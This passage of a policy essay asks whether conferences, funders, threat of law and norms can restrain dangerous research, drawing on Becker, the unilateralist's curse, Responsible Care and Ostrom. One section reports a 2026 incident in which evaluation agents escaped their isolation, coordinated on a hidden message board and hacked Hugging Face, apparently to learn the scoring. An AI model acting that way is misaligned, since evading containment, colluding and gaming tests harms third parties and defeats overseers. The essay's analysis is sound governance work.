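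Companies still take part in conferences. Google was the largest contributor to NeurIPS before Tsinghua overtook it, and the organisers of the 2026 conference include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and Nvidia. One of the ethics review chairs works at Microsoft Research. But companies choose which projects to submit, and can leave out any that are commercially valuable or embarrassing.

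A company can also delay publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The newspaper presented the delay mainly as a way to stay ahead of competitors, though such a delay might also give defenders time to prepare for a dangerous result. Companies also release work without going through a conference or journal, as OpenAI did with its 2023 report on GPT-4 and its 2026 mathematical results.

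Nobody outside the companies knows how much research they never publish. Counts of models miss abandoned projects and systems used only internally. Counts of papers miss even more, and a company that publishes hundreds of harmless papers a year may look open while keeping its most important methods secret.

The best argument that conferences can still influence companies is that many company researchers want to publish. A paper at NeurIPS helps them find their next job, and a company that forbids publication may struggle to recruit them. Conferences could therefore require company authors to show that someone independent of the project reviewed its risks before the experiment began. This might improve projects that researchers hope to publish, but it would not affect those that a company always meant to keep secret. Companies can also offer high salaries to people who agree not to publish.

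### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the scoring worked.

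No conference had a say in the evaluation beforehand, because it was OpenAI's internal test and there was no submission to review. The harm came from running the test rather than from publishing anything. Even a venue with strict rules could have intervened only if OpenAI had later submitted a paper about the test. Rejecting that paper would have been a mistake, because other developers needed to know what had gone wrong.

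After the break-in, a conference could have punished OpenAI by refusing all its papers. But to get the ban lifted, OpenAI would have had to change how it tests its main products, a much bigger concession than the promise that ended the KAIST boycott. The ban would also have mostly affected employees who had nothing to do with the break-in.

Governments had stronger powers, but they too acted only after the event. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic how they contain and test their models, because both had disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations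 of both companies as early as December. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to the higher of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. It is uncertain whether the Commission can use that power here, because some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers tests of this kind.

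## Theories of self-regulation and what they predict

The European Commission can threaten companies with large fines, but a conference can do little more than reject a paper. How much this difference matters depends on why people follow rules. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have given several explanations, and each implies a prediction about dangerous research that the cases can test.

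### The price of a breach

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if it offers more than any other use of the same time and resources. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is what the offender gains, in money or satisfaction, p is the chance of conviction, f is the penalty in money terms, and U converts each outcome into how much the person values it. For somebody who is indifferent to risk, this comes down to Y − pf. If Y is the gain over the best lawful alternative, the rule deters that person when pf is larger than Y.

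Suppose an author's paper breaks a conference's ethics rule. Any one conference has a 13% chance of catching it, in line with the NeurIPS experiment with two committees, and always rejects what it catches. The author can submit the paper elsewhere a few months later. If the delay reduces the paper's value by a fifth, the expected loss is 2.6% of that value (0.13 × 0.2), and the author gains from breaking the rule if doing so makes the paper even 3% more valuable. If the conference caught every such paper, the expected loss would still be only 20%. The chance that three conferences in a row reject the paper is about 1 in 450. If one rejection barred the paper from every venue, the expected loss would rise from 2.6% to 13% of the paper's value.

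A grant holder has more to lose. Suppose a virologist receives $500,000 a year in federal funds and would gain the equivalent of $100,000 by running a forbidden experiment under a harmless description. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the executive order behind the 2026 funding ban, set the maximum penalty at five years without federal life-science grants. That penalty would cost the virologist $2.5 million, so the experiment pays only if the chance of losing the grants is below 4%.

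Whether the chance is that high depends on how many of the scientists' statements are audited. The U.S. government sets a maximum of 25% but no minimum. If the review body audited 5% of statements and each audit had a 50% chance of exposing a lie, the virologist's expected loss would be $62,500, which is still less than the gain from the experiment. If it audited 25%, the expected loss would be $312,500. The order also lets the government treat a researcher's violation as the employer's, so a university that receives $300 million a year in life-science grants could lose $1.5 billion.

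Becker pointed out that catching people requires spending on police and courts, whereas raising a penalty can cost very little. If people responded only to pf, a government would do best with hardly any inspectors and an enormous penalty. But evidence from ordinary crime suggests that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the size of the penalty. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, reviews studies in which longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect, while the near certainty of a short jail term led people to pay overdue fines. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity.

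One reason, according to Nagin, is that an arrest can damage people's standing with friends, family and employers whatever the court then decides. A conference that keeps its ethics flags confidential loses most of this effect. Still, severity could matter more for a professor than for a burglar. In Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more strongly to a percentage increase in the penalty than to an equal percentage increase in the chance of conviction, and a professor with a laboratory and 20 staff may strongly dislike risk.

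Deterrence theory predicts that people will follow a rule when the enforcer can detect breaches with little effort and controls something offenders cannot get elsewhere. Ethics flags at ICLR fit this prediction, since authors who could take their papers elsewhere often ignored them. NIH's early rules on recombinant DNA are harder to judge, because poor detection also keeps the number of known breaches low.

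### When one group is enough

Deterrence theory is mainly about people who gain at others' expense. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that a harmful project can go ahead even if everyone able to start it wants only the common good. Suppose n groups could each do a dangerous experiment, and each independently has a chance q of judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 5%, this is 40% for ten groups and over 99% for a hundred.

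In their model the mistakes come from honest error. Each group's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single group has a 16% chance of thinking the project beneficial. With four groups, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The most optimistic group decides whether the project goes ahead, even if the average estimate is quite accurate. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may similarly have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less.

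The unilateralist's curse implies that restraint will fail as more groups become able to do the work, even if none of them becomes more reckless. GPT-2 is a small example. Several groups had replicated it and held back, but two people made a full-size model public.

Real groups do not decide independently, and this can make things better or worse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone in the field believes the same faulty safety study. If they do, each group has a 50% chance of going ahead; otherwise none does. Each group's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is only about 10%, whether there are ten groups or a hundred. But when groups do go ahead, about half of the field does so at once.

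Groups also differ in caution. If nine would never do the experiment and the tenth has a 50% chance of doing it, the average is still 5%, but the chance that somebody does it is 50%, compared with 40% if each of the ten had a 5% chance. Persuading the cautious nine to sign a pledge would not lower that chance. Embryo editing looked more like this than like ten equally tempted groups. Competition makes the problem worse, because every laboratory that holds back leaves the credit for being first to someone else.

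Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should conform to the group more than their own judgement suggests. Each person could share their evidence, allow for the possibility that they are the optimistic outlier, or accept a vote. In the example above, five groups acting separately would start the harmful project 58% of the time, compared with about 3% if they all obeyed a majority vote and their errors were independent. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 moratorium as an example of people agreeing to decide together, and they think the journals' 2003 screening agreement may have helped too.

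They also think it is difficult to choose the voters. A vote among those able to do the work may favour going ahead, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the skills. This fairly describes the 2012 flu pause, which the flu researchers themselves ended. Requiring everyone's consent can create the opposite bias, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone. The talks on autonomous weapons also had this problem.

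*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support conformity, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding much of the point. Many advances began with someone whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had first asked what most people with his security clearance thought. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars were once too deferential, so encouraging independence did good. Scientists now win prizes for being first, which may have removed that deference.

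The historical argument is persuasive for projects whose failures do limited damage, because a field can tolerate many failed mavericks for the sake of one who is right. But it is a poor guide to mirror bacteria, where a single mistake might be irreversible and no later success could make up for it.

### What a voluntary code did in the chemical industry

Researchers have measured the effects of a voluntary code unusually well in the chemical industry. Public trust in the industry collapsed in the 1980s, especially after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes, which listed more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. A board member described the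 association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had expelled nobody for falling short when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) assessed the results.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The data came from reports that American factories must file on their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. Because a large pesticide plant pollutes more than a small soap factory even if it is well run, they then compared each facility's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

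Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members of the programme, and members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but reductions sped up after 1990 only among firms outside the programme.

King and Lenox found no sign that the programme made its members improve faster than other firms, but their evidence is too weak to conclude that joining made firms worse. When they compared each firm with itself before and after joining, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, though this test had limited data because most members had joined at the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier.

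Two familiar problems could explain this. Firms with bad records may join to improve their image, and members may do less than they promised because nobody checks. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding, since the whole industry often suffers when one firm fails. *Policing Pollution* (1994) had already found collective action problems in Responsible Care from an Australian perspective.

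Expulsion seems to help with the first problem. In 2003 Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes and found that one with a credible threat of expulsion tended to attract cleaner firms, while programmes without such a threat could attract dirtier firms. Outside audits address the second problem, and the chemical association later made independent certification compulsory. King and Lenox suspected that "informed outsiders" should do both the checking and the punishing, because members have reasons to go easy on one another or to use the rules against competitors.

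For AI, this predicts that a pledge with no audit and no expulsion, such as the 2017 Asilomar principles, will attract signatures from companies that want a better reputation, and will not make them safer than companies that refuse to sign. But nobody can run King and Lenox's test on the signatories, because no public register records each company's dangerous experiments the way the emissions data recorded pollution.

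### The threat of a law

King and Lenox contrast the chemical firms with American nuclear power companies, whose self-regulatory body had a good reputation for reducing the risk of accidents. That body could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which one scholar of the industry called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The body twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

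The threat of a law can also put pressure on an industry. Nash found that trade associations had imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government considered unsafe or untrustworthy. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled firms that clean up just enough that campaigning for a law isn't worth the trouble. They measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, and found that firms cut toxic releases more where membership had grown.

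The threat of a strict law influences a field as a whole more than it influences each member. Suppose such a law would cost each of 100 laboratories $1 million, and one scandal raises the chance of the law by one percentage point. The scandal's expected cost to the field is $1 million, but the laboratory that caused it bears only $10,000 of that. The field therefore has good reason to set up inspections, while each laboratory may still be tempted to cheat. The threat also gives a laboratory that has already broken the rules a new reason to keep quiet, and its colleagues may want to help it do so. The UCSF breach of 1977 may be an example.

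If the threat of legislation keeps voluntary rules in place, the rules should tighten when a law looks likely and loosen when it does not. The recombinant DNA rules did loosen after the bills failed, but scientists were also learning that the experiments were safer than they had feared, so the timing fits both explanations. Berg's 1974 letter fits the threat explanation poorly, since it came before Congress had shown much interest.

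Privately funded virology may offer a cleaner test. In May 2025 the White House gave officials 180 days to prepare a strategy for governing research done without federal money and to propose legislation to fill any gaps in their powers. That deadline passed in November 2025, and in July 2026 the government said only that a working group would explore the matter. If companies take the threat of legislation seriously, we would expect them to set up their own reviews before any bill appears. If hardly any do, the threat is probably too distant to make them regulate themselves.

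### Ostrom's conditions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had managed shared resources without a regulator or private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade residents to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Everyone could count the cows, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money.

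Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements mostly shared eight features:

- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules suited to local conditions
- a say for users in changing the rules
- monitors who are users or answer to them
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- a government that lets users organise themselves
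- for large systems, smaller units inside bigger ones

Machine learning conferences meet several of these conditions when they govern their own reviewing. ICML knew who its reviewers were, surveyed them before writing its rules on language models, checked their reviews, and punished heavier use of the models more severely. Conferences meet far fewer of the conditions when they try to govern dangerous research, because they cannot identify everyone who might do it or monitor the experiments. Ostrom's account therefore predicts that they will govern reviewing better than research, and so far they have.

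King and Lenox identify a deeper difference, which is whether those who cause harm also suffer it. A fisherman who helps to empty a lake soon has fewer fish to catch, but a chemical company that pollutes a river may lose only its reputation, which it can protect by changing public opinion instead of polluting less. Researchers are in between, since a virologist may be the first person to catch an escaped virus, but the victims of a published attack method are mostly strangers.

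### Three fields compared

The theories agree on which features of a field should make it easier to govern:

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–77 | Gain-of-function research, 2012–26 | Machine learning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | Few at first, rising quickly | Few for the ferret experiments, many more under the 2026 definition | A few companies for the largest models, thousands of groups for smaller ones |
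| Main funder | NIH, in the United States | Federal agencies, in the United States | Companies, for the most advanced work |
| Physical chokepoints | Enzymes, certified bacteria and plasmids | Virus samples, high-containment laboratories | Advanced chips and data centres for the largest models, little for the rest |
| Commercial stakes | Low in 1974, high for insulin by 1977 | Fairly low | Very high |
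| Routes around the venue | Other journals, patents, company work | Other journals, preprints, private or foreign funding | Preprints, the next conference, direct release, secrecy |
| Clarity of the forbidden act | High: two listed types of experiment | High in the 2012 pause, disputed in the 2026 policy | High for rules on reviewing, low for dangerous research |

In 1974 almost every row favoured restraint. The commercial row changed first, with the race to clone the gene for insulin.

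The last row explains some of the trouble with gain-of-function policy. A clear, narrow rule is easier to enforce but leaves more of the dangerous work uncovered. The 2012 pause was clear because it specified one virus and one property, but it left out similar work on other flu viruses. The 2026 ban closes that gap with broader wording, but Reardon found that this wording worries even some supporters of tighter regulation.

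Machine learning should be treated as two cases. Only a few companies can train the largest models, and they need chips and buildings that a government could count. The small number of companies makes the unilateralist's curse milder, but their commercial incentives are strong, and conferences control neither their money nor their equipment. By contrast, thousands of people could, without asking anyone, try a method that runs on a small public model, so at least one dissenter is nearly certain. Conferences have more influence over many of these people, who want to publish, but rejecting papers will not stop the others.

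### Following rules without fear

Many scholars think this gives too much weight to penalties. In the rival view, which King and Lenox set out before testing it, an association can shame its members, teach them new values, and spread good practice without punishing anyone. Over time, members may come to see themselves as careful engineers or scientists and stop asking whether they would gain from carelessness. Becker allowed for this only in passing, noting that "education" might make people more law-abiding.

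Tyler's earlier book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) has some of the best-known evidence. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents and found that they obeyed the law largely because they thought it was right or saw the authorities as legitimate. Their estimate of the risk of punishment mattered less. He relied on their own reports, mostly of minor offences such as speeding and littering, and people may prefer to say they obey out of principle rather than fear.

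Penalties can also weaken a sense of duty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Israel. Six introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after they dropped the fine. The parents apparently came to treat lateness as something they could buy. A conference that replaced an appeal to conscience with a minor, predictable penalty could have the same effect on researchers.

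Several cases in this history are hard to explain without norms, including the 1974 moratorium, which nobody enforced, and the many ICML reviewers who said they had kept their promise not to use a language model.

But Responsible Care relied on these informal pressures, and its members improved no faster than other firms. Norms should also be strongest in a small field where people trained together and expect to meet again. That describes molecular biology in 1974 much better than machine learning, which draws newcomers from many disciplines and countries every year.

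Even a strong norm may not prevent a breach when many groups can act. If ten groups act independently, each needs less than about a 1% chance of breaking the rule to keep the chance of any breach below 10%. For a hundred groups, the limit is about 0.1%. Training can plausibly make most researchers careful, but no profession has trained its members so well that only one in a thousand breaks an important rule.
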